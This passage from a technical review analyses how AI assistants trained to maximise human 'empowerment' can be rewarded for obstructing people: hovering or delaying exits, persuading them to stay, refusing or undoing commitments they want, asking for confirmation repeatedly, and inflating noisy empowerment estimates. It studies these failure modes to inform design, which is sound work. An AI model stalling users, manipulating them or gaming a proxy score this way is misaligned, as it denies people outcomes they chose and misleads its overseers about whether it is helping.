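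**Persuasion.** The assistant can leave every exit open and talk the person out of using them. Capacity stays at 2 bits or more at each step because the person could still leave. Effective empowerment falls to zero if the person always gives in, but partial persuasion raises it. For example, if staying counts as an action, the assistant might persuade the person to stay three times in four, with the person taking each exit equally often the rest of the time. The discounted sum of effective empowerment, looking one step ahead, is then 4.0 bits, twice what it would be if they left on the first step. The sum is higher because an observer learns something each time the person stays, and the measure counts that information as influence.

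**Reversible choices.** The assistant can build passages between the four places, so that a person who has taken one exit can still reach the others. The person then has 2 bits at every step, for a total of 20. This is a real gain for someone who might have chosen badly, but some outcomes are worth having only because they are final. A seller who accepts an offer on a house wants the sale to go through, and a sale that either side can cancel at any time is a different and usually worse outcome. If the measure treats these two outcomes as the same, it counts the loss of finality as a gain in empowerment, even when nobody has explicitly asked to be bound.

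An evaluator can look for delay by measuring how long people take to get what they ask for. Persuasion is harder to judge, because good advice can also lead people to stay where they are, as when an assistant tells someone at the wrong station not to board the train.

### The choice of horizon

Hovering might seem to be a problem only for an assistant that doesn't look far enough ahead. A real lander crashes when it runs out of fuel, and its crew may have years of work to do on the ground, so over a long enough period, landing safely would leave them with more options than hovering.

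A version of the junction tests this argument. Suppose the pilot has 2 bits of empowerment in the air and 1 bit on the ground, where the craft can still drive about. There is fuel for ten steps, and a crash leaves 0 bits for good. An assistant that considers only the next step will hover until the fuel runs out. One that sums empowerment far into the future, with γ = 0.99, compares these totals (calculated by hand):

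| Plan | Discounted sum |
|---|---|
| Hover until the fuel runs out, then crash | 19.1 bits |
| Land at once | 100 bits |
| Hover for nine steps, then land | 108.6 bits |

Looking ahead does get the pilot onto the ground. But the highest-scoring plan is to land at the last possible moment, even if the pilot wants to land much earlier, because the air still offers more options than the ground. A designer who relied on a long horizon would get an assistant that burned nearly all the fuel before landing.

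A long horizon also discourages spending. Suppose a person has $1,000 and the measure counts one possible purchase for every whole-dollar price they can afford. Their empowerment is log2 1,000 = 9.97 bits. A $100 meal reduces it to log2 900 = 9.81 bits, a loss of 0.15 bits. If they never replace the money, the loss recurs at every later step. The discounted total is 1.5 bits at γ = 0.9, 15 at γ = 0.99 and 152 at γ = 0.999 (calculated by hand), but the pleasure of the meal doesn't depend on γ. An assistant that looks far enough ahead will therefore advise against almost any meal that costs more than necessary, and also against spending the savings later.

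Some spending converts one kind of option into another. Dinner with friends may lead to invitations, help or a job, and a measure that included those would be higher as a result. An expensive meal eaten alone at home leads to none of these. The person wants it for its own sake, and satisfying that want does not increase empowerment at any horizon.

One could measure empowerment only up to a fixed time, but the choice of cut-off would distort the advice. A three-year horizon counts the evenings lost to a four-year degree but none of the benefits of graduating, so the degree looks much worse than it would with a five-year horizon. Different activities need different horizons, and choosing them requires knowing what the person is trying to do. A more modest proposal is to use empowerment only for a person's long-term interests and learn their short-term wishes from their behaviour. That would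 allow the meal, but the assistant would again have to infer the person's goals for a large part of its everyday work.

### What a goal costs in empowerment

The conflict between reaching a goal and keeping options open also has a formal treatment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, study a single agent that has a goal of its own, without an assistant. They ask how much empowerment the agent can keep while still making adequate progress:

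$$\max_{p(a^h \mid s)} I(S_{t+h};\, A^h \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A^h)\right] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Here $A^h$ is a sequence of h actions and $S_{t+h}$ is the state it leads to. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence and then acts as well as possible, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the minimum average Q that the designer will accept. This minimum is the only difference from ordinary empowerment, and it excludes patterns of action that lead too far from the goal.

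Catenacci Volpi and Polani set a weight μ on progress toward the goal. At μ = 0 the agent cares only about empowerment, and at very high values it takes the best route to the goal. In a nine-by-nine maze where every step reduced the reward by one point, an agent with μ = 0 had an average empowerment of 1.93 bits, looking two steps ahead, and its expected reward was 1.78 points below the best possible. As μ rose, both the empowerment and the shortfall in reward fell toward zero. The agent lost options because few were compatible with going straight to the goal. We should therefore expect a person's empowerment to fall when they are succeeding in moving toward a goal.

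The conflict is sharper when the goal lies beyond a narrow tunnel, because an agent in the tunnel can do little except go forward or back. In one of the simulated mazes, the shortest route to the goal ran through such a tunnel, and the way around was much longer. With μ = 0.03, the agent walked to the entrance and stopped. With μ = 0.04, it stopped one cell in. With μ = 0.17, it went through and reached the goal.

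The agent hovered with no copilot involved, even though its objective included the goal. This is probably because Q is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from some later point on, so an agent that waits at the entrance keeps getting credit for a journey it never makes. An assistant scored by what the person could still achieve can likewise get credit for things the person never achieves.

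Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that keeping options open helps when goals change without warning. They tested this by moving the goal to a random place after the agent had taken five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, an agent that had avoided the tunnel did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. Any advantage was small for a test designed around sudden changes of goal. They also counted reward only from the moment the goal moved, which leaves out what the agent loses by taking the detour when the goal stays put.

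The simulations also include a case in which the agent lost little by keeping its options open. It had two goals to choose from, and it walked along a corridor that led toward both, committing to one only where the routes split. An assistant likewise serves a person by helping them keep two plans open while both require the same next step. It starts to inflate the empowerment score if it keeps both plans open after their next steps differ.

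### Giving delay a price

Besides lowering the weight on empowerment, a designer can choose a measure that falls when the person has to wait. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power does this by discounting goals that take longer to reach. Suppose each of the four exits leads to a different goal, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. A person who can leave in one step has capability 0.9 for each goal, which gives log2(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits. If the assistant will hold them for ten steps, the measure is −1.04 bits. If it will never let them go, every capability is zero and the measure is negative infinity (all calculated by hand).

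The discount makes permanent hovering the assistant's worst option, but the incentive to delay remains because the person still loses three attainable goals by leaving. After going through an exit, they have attained one goal and can attain no other, which gives log2 1 = 0 bits. If the designer adds up goal-attainment power over time with the same γ, the totals are as follows.

| Steps until the person leaves | Discounted sum of goal-attainment power |
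|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 bits |
| 2 | 2.92 bits |
| 5 | 4.19 bits |
| 10 | 0.45 bits |

By a hand calculation, the assistant scores highest when it keeps the person waiting for five steps. If the designer instead measures empowerment only once, at the start of the interaction, immediate release scores highest. But a single measurement misses any options the assistant takes away later. An assistant could open all four exits to get a high initial score, then lock the person into a place they had expected to be able to leave.

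### What people do to keep options open

Experiments on human choice suggest that people will pay to keep options that are worth nothing to them. So although it would be simpler to ask people whether they want their options kept open, or to watch what they do, neither method seems reliable.

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three doors. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any of the three rooms paid 3 cents on average, though players had to discover for themselves that the rooms paid equally. A click on another door moved the player to that room but paid nothing. The doors were always available to some players, while for others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

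Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They gave up 14% of their possible earnings by switching, compared with 8% for the others. A player who kept all three doors would finish with log2 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment but would earn less than a player who stayed in a single room until the other doors vanished and finished with zero bits (empowerment values calculated by hand).

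Some switching is a sensible way to learn what the rooms pay, so Shin and Ariely ran a second experiment with 105 people and told some of them that all the rooms had the same average payoff. These players still switched more when doors could vanish. In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players also paid 3 cents for each switch. Across players with and without the fee, the average was 13.3 switches when doors could vanish and 5.4 when they could not.

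The fourth experiment, with 91 people, separated the wish for flexibility from the dislike of losing something. Some players could bring back a vanished door at no charge, so its disappearance didn't reduce their flexibility. They switched 10.4 times, closer to the 12.8 switches of players who lost doors for good than to the 6.1 of players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss played a larger part than the desire for flexibility.

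Later experiments reproduced the basic effect and found limits to it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. Players again switched more when doors could vanish, but they let more doors go when some rooms paid clearly better than others. They typically kept one to three doors in that case, and four to six when all the rooms paid the same. These numbers are rough because each group had eight people.

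Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, ran a similar game with 63 students and found 8.9 switches when rooms could close and 5.5 when they could not. They also varied what players expected. Players switched most, and the threat of closure had its largest effect, when they had heard that a slot machine would pay less the longer they used it. Keeping other options open makes sense when the current one may run out, so Neth and colleagues question whether the behaviour is irrational. People may bring to the game a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

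Because of this effect, an assistant that learns from behaviour may conclude that people value every option they work to keep. An assistant rewarded for empowerment could also exploit the effect by warning people that an option is about to close, prompting them to work for things they don't want. The door games involved no assistant, so this second danger is only an inference from them.

People also seem to misjudge how reversible choices affect them. For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) ran a photography course in which Harvard students made two prints and had to give one away. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and others had to make a final choice. Over those days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept by a wider margin than students who could still swap, although only one student asked to swap. Other students,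 asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

Students in the photography course knew beforehand whether their choice was final, so they might have chosen more carefully when it was. In a second study, Gilbert and Ebert told people whether their choice was final only after they had chosen an art poster. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice liked their poster more than before, while those who could exchange it within a month did not. When the researchers described both versions of this study to 89 other students, 66% said they would prefer to be in the one that allowed exchanges.

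These findings come from 25 people in the photography study and 29 in the poster study, and both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without direct replications, they are provisional. They also concern how much people like what they have, which differs from whether they can get what they want. Someone who can't return a poster may just come to accept it.

Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that reversible choices are valuable when people know little about what they are choosing, such as a job or a place to live. An assistant that secures a trial period for a new tenant has therefore probably helped, even if the tenant stays. An assistant that preserves someone's option to exchange one familiar poster for another is less likely to have helped, although measured empowerment rises by the same amount. A survey would probably not reveal this difference, because most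 people would say they wanted the option to exchange.

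## Refusing or delaying commitments the person wants to make

Sometimes a person wants a choice because it rules out others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family deciding to have a child. They will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason. Myers and colleagues describe such conflicts, where pursuing one goal limits the capacity to pursue others, as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

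Stephen Zhao, commenting online on a proposal to align AI by means of human empowerment, adds the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both groups knowingly choose to be able to do very little until the trip or protest ends. The copilot that hovered instead of landing is the closest thing to experimental evidence that an assistant would obstruct such choices. The other evidence comes from argument and calculation.

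### What the assistant gains by refusing

Suppose a person chooses among four options in every period and, in the first period only, may also bind themselves to one particular option for the next ten. If the assistant allows this and the person does it, their empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits in the first period, because being bound is a fifth outcome, and zero in each of the next ten. If the assistant refuses, their empowerment is 2 bits in each of the eleven periods. Refusing therefore scores 22 bits in total and allowing scores 2.32. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, refusing scores 13.7 bits and allowing still scores 2.32 (calculated by hand).

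The assistant would score even higher, at 22.32 bits, if the person had the right to bind themselves but never used it. By a hand calculation, allowing the commitment scores higher than refusing it only if the person has less than about a 1.6% chance of going through with it. An assistant trained on such a total would offer commitments only to people who don't want them.

Measuring capacity over a longer horizon doesn't help. Over all eleven periods, a free person can produce 4^11 different courses of events, or 22 bits, and one of these comes from choosing the same option every time. Capacity already includes that course, so a contract that helps a smoker get through six months without cigarettes doesn't increase capacity.

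Effective empowerment can fall when a resolution succeeds. If the outcome is whether a person smoked that day, someone trying to quit smoking who gives in on half of all days, at random, has 1 bit of effective empowerment per day, while someone who never gives in has 0 bits (calculated by hand).

### Why people bind themselves

Self-control is the reason for wanting commitments that economists have studied most. In models that go back to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz, people are more impatient about near-term trade-offs than about the same trade-offs later. A common version multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor below 1. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimated this factor at 0.55 for members of an American gym, and the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66.

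Suppose a visit on Friday takes a member $7 worth of effort and brings a later benefit worth $9.66. On Monday both are in the future, so the factor shrinks them equally and the visit looks worthwhile. On Friday the effort is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so it counts for only 0.55 × $9.66 = $5.31 (calculated by hand), and the member stays at home. A member who foresaw this on Monday might want to make staying at home expensive.

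Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account in 2001, in which a tempting option is costly even to someone who resists it. They value a menu A as

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

where u is how good an option is and v is how tempting it is. Let salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and let chips have u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10. If chips are on the menu too, the person still picks salad, since 10 is more than 4 + 5, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 because resisting takes effort. Adding the chips raises empowerment from 0 bits to 1 and halves the value of the menu (calculated by hand).

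People may bind themselves to gain an advantage in bargaining, not only to guard against weakness of will. The economist Thomas Schelling is known for arguing that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $300,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $400,000. If the seller knows the buyer's limit, they can hold out for $390,000. But if the buyer has arranged their money so that they cannot pay more than $320,000, and the seller believes this and has no other buyer, the seller's best choice is to accept $320,000. If an assistant quietly kept a way for the buyer to pay more, the buyer would lose this advantage as soon as the seller found out.

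People also bind themselves so that others can rely on them. A bank lends to someone who has signed a contract to repay, and a business partner may give up another job because of a promise. Some of these commitments bring new options later, such as a house bought with the loan. A measure with a long enough horizon would count those options, but not what a couple gets from promising to stay together if the promise gives neither of them new options.

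### Locked savings and smoking contracts

Field experiments show that a substantial minority of people will accept a restriction without being paid to. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Clients could not undo the restriction except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account.

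After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who got the offer than in a control group that got none, or about 81% of what they had held before. The average includes clients who declined, so the change among those who accepted was presumably larger. But half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening one, and the difference only just passed a lenient test of significance. The bank had also sent marketers to a third group to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. Average savings did not grow significantly more among clients offered the locked account than in this third group, although those clients were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

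Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. Inertia may explain some of this, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that clients felt trapped and were waiting to withdraw their money.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher commitment with the same bank. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Eleven percent of smokers offered the contract signed it, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

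At six months, smokers who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. In a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, the difference was 3.4 to 5.7 points, depending on how the researchers counted people they could not test. Only 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then, so the relative effect was large. A collector visited most signers weekly, which may have added social pressure. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers had ties to a company that sells commitment contracts.

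About two thirds of the people who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had usually deposited less than those who succeeded, and that some of them reported smoking less. An assistant that refused all such contracts would have spared these people the loss, but some others would have kept smoking.

The locked account may have served purposes other than self-control. Giné and colleagues suggest that it could keep savings away from a spouse, or give the saver a way out of informal arrangements for sharing money. Being unable to withdraw helps such a client in the same way that being unable to pay more helps the house buyer. An assistant that offered to unlock the account whenever the client asked would make it useless as an excuse.

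### Commitments made by mistake

A request for a commitment is weaker evidence of what someone wants than these results suggest. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer is never financially better, so taking it makes sense mainly for someone who wants an incentive to go. Yet 64% took it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

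The researchers also offered the opposite contract, under which members received the $80 only if they made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, though hardly anyone can need help with both. Carrera and colleagues found that neither confusion between the two contracts nor inattention explained the result. They attribute much of the demand to errors in judging what the contracts were worth.

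People who overestimate their future willpower make a different mistake. The average gym member behaved as though the factor applied to future benefits were 0.55 but expected it to be 0.84. For the $7 visit, such a member would expect the benefit to count for $8.11 on the day, but it would count for only $5.31 (calculated by hand). The member would accept a penalty for missing visits because they would expect never to pay it.

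Carrera and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the contracts left those who took them worse off on average, by the equivalent of $7.91 for the 8-visit target, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. The contracts did increase exercise, but many people missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. The estimates apply to one kind of contract with one all-or-nothing target, and Carrera and colleagues say that other contracts or settings could turn out differently.

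Savers who design their own contracts can make the same mistake. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment with low-income savers, clients chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. Take-up was 27% for this account and 42% for one that only restricted withdrawals, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary.

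An assistant that sets up a binding commitment whenever someone asks will harm some people. The remedy depends on the mistake. Asking again can catch a slip or a careless judgement, but someone who is confident they will go to the gym will confirm every time, and facts help them more. Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members their own past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will come. This lowered demand for contracts that committed them to more visits. An assistant could give similar facts in a minute and then let the person decide.

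### How many times to ask

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8 gives conditions under which asking for confirmation increases goal-attainment power. In the model, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B. Before receiving the order, the assistant commits to acting only after the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. At each of these k steps, the person makes a mistake with probability ε. If they make no mistakes, the assistant does what they wanted. If they make a mistake at every step, it does the other action. Otherwise, they start again.

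Each round takes k steps, so a person who discounts by γ per step has capability

$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\right]}$$

for each of the two goals. The numerator is the discounted chance of getting everything right in the first round. The denominator adds the chances from later rounds, and the expression in square brackets is the probability of having to start again. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, Heitzig and Potham find that k = 2 is best, which means that the assistant asks once. The table shows why. The figures were calculated by hand, using ζ = 2 for the weight on reliable goals.

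| Confirmations | Chance of the wrong result in the end | Average steps before the assistant acts | Capability for each goal | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |
| 7 | Almost zero | 18.6 | 0.837 | 0.49 bits |

The first question removes nearly all the errors with little delay. Further questions mostly waste the person's time, because one mistaken "no" sends them back to the start. If the error rate is 1%, acting at once is slightly better than asking. At 30%, the assistant should ask twice. At 50%, it should not ask at all, because the person is answering at random and the answers carry no information. All these results were calculated by hand.

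The assistant eventually obeys because a rule under which it never acted would make both capabilities zero. But the result assumes a perfectly impatient assistant, one that considers only the person's power immediately after it commits to a rule. A patient assistant has a further reason to wait because, as Heitzig and Potham note, delaying an irreversible action leaves the person with the power to decide for longer.

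The table allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the assistant adds up the person's power over time, each step of waiting adds the figure in the last column, and nothing remains to decide once the assistant has acted. One confirmation then gives a total of 2.2 bits, and seven give 9.1, the highest total for any number of confirmations (calculated by hand). An assistant maximizing this total would keep the person answering the same question for about 19 steps on average, and could still accurately describe itself as obeying confirmed orders.

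Heitzig and Potham say that an assistant maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation. This is true if the assistant considers only a single moment, but one that sums capacity over many steps also gains by waiting, as the junction with four exits showed. It would therefore have a reason to ask, though its purpose would be to delay the person's choice rather than to prevent errors.

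The model also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. This is reasonable when someone presses the wrong button, but not when the gym member overestimates their willpower, because the same error affects both their first and second answers. An assistant that counted each answer as fresh evidence would be too confident after one confirmation.

### Commitments by the assistant itself

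Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 9 covers commitments made by the assistant, which their measure clearly rewards. Suppose the assistant can promise, irrevocably and before the person acts, how it will behave in every situation. Suppose also that the person is perfectly rational, gives some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out, and has goals that don't depend on whether the assistant makes a promise. Then, by this measure, the assistant can do no better than to commit to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway, and in most cases this is strictly better than making no promise.

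The proof compares two worlds, one with the promise and one without, in which the assistant behaves identically. The promise lets the person choose the best response to what the assistant will do rather than to a guess, so their chance of attaining any goal is at least as high with it. For example, a person can reach a room through a door the assistant would certainly open, or by another route that works 80% of the time. If they think the assistant has only an even chance of opening the door, they take the other route. After a binding promise they use the door, which raises their chance of success from 80% to 100% (calculated by hand).

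A promise made by the assistant removes only some of the assistant's own options, so it doesn't lower the person's measured power, whereas a promise made by the person does. A designer who reads that an assistant "favours commitments" should check whether the result is about the assistant's commitments or the person's.

Proposition 9 has a practical use here. An assistant could commit in advance to carrying out a person's confirmed request to be bound, as the rule in Proposition 8 requires for A and B. It could not then back out when the request lowered its score. The result is limited because it assumes a perfectly rational person and because, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, nobody can communicate every detail of a complicated policy. But a promise about one type of request is much easier to explain.

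### Whether goal-attainment power discourages self-binding

Heitzig and Potham make their assistant averse to periods in which people have little power. Their 2025 version lists limiting how much the assistant trades power at one time for power at another as a design aim. This protects a person from an assistant that would disempower them now for a larger gain later. A person who makes a binding commitment chooses the same kind of trade, so the aversion might lead the assistant to obstruct them.

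For a single person with a predictable future, and with the parameters for aversion to inequality between people and to uncertainty both set to 1, the long-term score is

$$L = -\log_2 \sum_{t} \gamma_r^{\,t}\; 2^{-\eta I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the person's goal-attainment power in period t, $\gamma_r$ is how much weight the assistant gives each period relative to the one before, and η sets the strength of the aversion. Because of the minus sign, the assistant acts to keep the sum small. With η = 1, a period adds 1 to the sum if the person can attain one goal (0 bits), 1/4 if they can attain four (2 bits), and nothing if their power is unlimited.

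Suppose each period brings four new goals that lapse when it ends, and the person gives up three of them in each of ten periods in return for more power afterwards. Without discounting, the ten bound periods add 7.5 to the sum compared with staying free. Each later period can take off at most 0.25, even if the person becomes all-powerful, so recovery takes more than 30 periods. If the person can afterwards attain 16 goals per period instead of four, recovery takes 40 periods. An assistant that simply added up bits would, in that same case, count the loss as made up after 10 (all figures calculated by hand).

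Discounting sharpens the contrast. By a hand calculation, if $\gamma_r$ is below about 0.97, no later gain would justify the ten bound periods, however large or long-lasting. A plain discounted sum has no such cut-off. Even at 0.9, gaining 3.7 bits in every later period (about 53 goals instead of four) would justify the binding. So the aversion discourages self-binding more strongly than a plain sum of the same measure would.

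The penalty is much smaller when the person can still attain their other goals later. If the other three goals remain attainable after the ten periods and the person discounts by 0.99 per period, their capability for each is still 0.90 on the day they commit. Their goal-attainment power that day is 1.79 bits, compared with 2 for someone who hasn't committed (calculated by hand). The measure would therefore penalize a six-month lock on savings fairly lightly, since the client can spend the money later, and penalize parenthood more, since it permanently closes some possibilities.

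Including weakness of will in the human model helps only partly. Suppose three of the four goals are easy and the fourth, such as not smoking, succeeds 10% of the time without help and every time under a binding contract. The contract raises goal-attainment power at the moment of choice from 1.59 bits to 2, because the person can now reliably attain any of the four goals. This is an improvement on capacity. But a person who signs has 0 bits in each of the ten bound periods, since they will attain the goal they signed for and none of the others.

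If the assistant thinks each goal is equally likely, it expects a quarter of people to sign. A hand calculation shows that it will withhold the contract whenever $\gamma_r$ is above about a third, and $\gamma_r$ would normally be higher than that for an assistant that cares about the person's future at all. The problem is that the measure still counts three goals the person has decided not to pursue, because the assistant is not supposed to know which goal they hold. These results were derived for this reference from the published formulas, and Heitzig and Potham do not discuss the case.

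### The person who asks to be released

An assistant that allows a commitment can still undermine it later. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and tells them not to release him even if he begs. An assistant rewarded for empowerment would untie him on request, because releasing someone after the first of ten bound periods restores 2 bits of empowerment in each of the remaining nine. It could also increase its expected reward by reminding him that he can ask.

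The question of which of two conflicting requests should count also comes up in psychiatry. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to overrule the patient's refusal of treatment in a future episode of illness. The patient draws it up with the treatment team and, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent to refuse.

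*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 565 people in Britain who reported a bipolar diagnosis. Of these, 82% favoured the directives, and most of them said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Another 12% were against, and 40% of this group said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list surveyed completed the survey, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general. The answers do show that many people with direct experience of such episodes want an earlier decision to override a later one, and that others firmly do not.

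The locked savings account suggests that the assistant and the person should agree on the grounds for release when the person makes the commitment. The bank released money to clients who had a hospital bill or a death certificate, but not to clients who merely regretted opening the account. This rule is more workable than favouring whichever request leaves more options, which cannot settle the problem.

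### Telling a pause from a refusal

A pause serves the person if it corrects errors and then ends. The assistant should state at the start how many times it will ask, and keep to it. Repeated questions with no stated limit are a warning sign, as is a process that restarts whenever the person hesitates or changes a detail. For a decision with large consequences, the assistant can instead set a date on which it will act unless the person withdraws. A good pause also gives the person information they did not have, such as their record of past gym visits.

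The pause should come before the commitment takes effect. A right to cancel afterwards suits an impulse purchase, but it would ruin the house buyer's bargaining position and let the smoker back out during the first craving. Waiting also has a drawback, because someone who asks to be bound in a moment of resolve may no longer ask next week, and it can be unclear which state of mind is the mistake.

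The most informative check is whether the assistant treats choices that narrow a person's options the same way as choices that widen them. A fair comparison uses two requests that are equally hard to reverse and would do equal harm if they were mistakes. Signing a ten-year contract and opening a savings account don't qualify, because the contract is harder to undo and deserves more care. For example, one person asks to sell an inherited house for cash, and another asks to spend the same amount on a home for life. Both steps are hard to reverse, but the sale increases the person's options, since cash can buy many things, while the purchase reduces them. If the assistant asks the seller to confirm once and the buyer five times, it is probably protecting its empowerment score.

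A designer could also change the score. One way is to detect when a person intends to commit and then switch from increasing their options to helping with their goal. Zhao mentions this idea but doubts that it would work, since the assistant would have to infer intentions and goals, which is error-prone. Another way is to keep counting the options that a person has deliberately given up. In the example with four options and ten bound periods, allowing the commitment would then score 22.32 bits and refusing it 22 (calculated by hand), so the assistant would no longer gain by refusing.

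This correction removes the assistant's penalty when people sign away options, so it could talk them into commitments they don't need, or record a restriction it imposed as something they had agreed to. Before giving the assistant any credit for the lost options, the designer would have to verify that each commitment was the person's own idea and that they understood it. The gym members who accepted contracts for both more and fewer visits show that a signature is not enough to establish this.

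## Estimates that rise without any gain in control

Most of the figures so far were exact because a corridor with four doors is small enough to work out by hand. Designers can seldom do this for a real task. An exact calculation needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions, and a Lunar Lander player with six actions has 6^20, or about 3.7 million billion, possible sequences of 20 steps. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, then repeatedly adjusts the mix of sequences until the mutual information stops rising. Du and colleagues note that it doesn't scale to long horizons or large sets of states and actions.

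Assistants train on estimates of a person's empowerment. An estimate can rise without the person gaining any control, and the assistant gets the same reward as if they had.

### Variance in place of capacity

For their spacecraft copilot, Du and colleagues replaced capacity with the variance of the craft's end points over ten simulated trajectories of random actions. Counting distinct end points would be pointless because position is continuous and nearly every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. They compared this variance measure with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum and found the same general pattern, with the highest value when the pendulum stands upright.

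Variance is a misleading estimate of empowerment when something other than the person moves the end points. Suppose a person can choose between two outcomes, at −1 and +1 on a line. Random choices give a variance of 1, and the person has 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose the wind decides the end point, whatever the person does, with a standard deviation of 2. The variance is 4 and empowerment is 0 bits (calculated by hand). An assistant rewarded for variance would replace the first situation with the second, taking away the person's choice.

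Unlike capacity, variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Someone who can reach −3, −1, 1 and 3 has 2 bits of empowerment, and choosing among them at random gives a variance of 5. If the assistant blocks the two middle outcomes, empowerment falls to 1 bit but the variance rises to 9 (calculated by hand).

The substitute works under conditions that a simple formula makes clear. If the person's influence on the end point and the noise both follow bell curves, the mutual information is

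$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance the person causes and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. The simulated trajectories show only the sum of the two. If the noise is equal in all states, a larger sum means more information, so the ranking of states is correct. If the noise varies, the ranking can reverse. With $\sigma_c^2 = 4$, increasing the noise variance from 1 to 16 raises the sum from 5 to 20 and lowers the information from 1.16 bits to 0.16 (calculated by hand). Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes even noise and a strong signal, and that noise which differs between states can mislead it.

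Using variance also worked less well than counting distinct states in the gridworld. With the person trapped in a corner, the assistant that used variance succeeded in 99% of trials and the person needed 8.79 steps on average, compared with 100% and 5.24 steps for the assistant that counted states. With the person at the centre, both assistants always succeeded, but the person needed an average of 6.71 steps with variance and 4.8 with counting. The assistant using variance occasionally blocked the goal. Nothing in this gridworld moves by itself, so these errors probably come from measuring the distance between states instead of their number. The errors are small, and the variance bonus did help real players land the spacecraft, so the method can be good enough where the noise is even.

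A designer can remove most of the effect of noise by simulating each random sequence of actions several times and measuring how much the averages differ between sequences. With only five repeats, the averages in the windy example would still have a variance of about 0.8 from noise, close to the 1 that a real choice between −1 and +1 produces (calculated by hand). The designer therefore also has to estimate this remaining noise from the spread within each sequence and subtract it. The correction does not address the effect of distance, and running ten sequences five times each takes 50 simulations per state instead of ten, which is a serious drawback for a copilot that learns while someone is playing.

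Noise also inflates estimates that count distinct end states. If a passer-by wanders at random over eight cells and the state includes their position, the count can be up to eight times as high, which raises the estimate by up to 3 bits (calculated by hand).

### Two learned ratios

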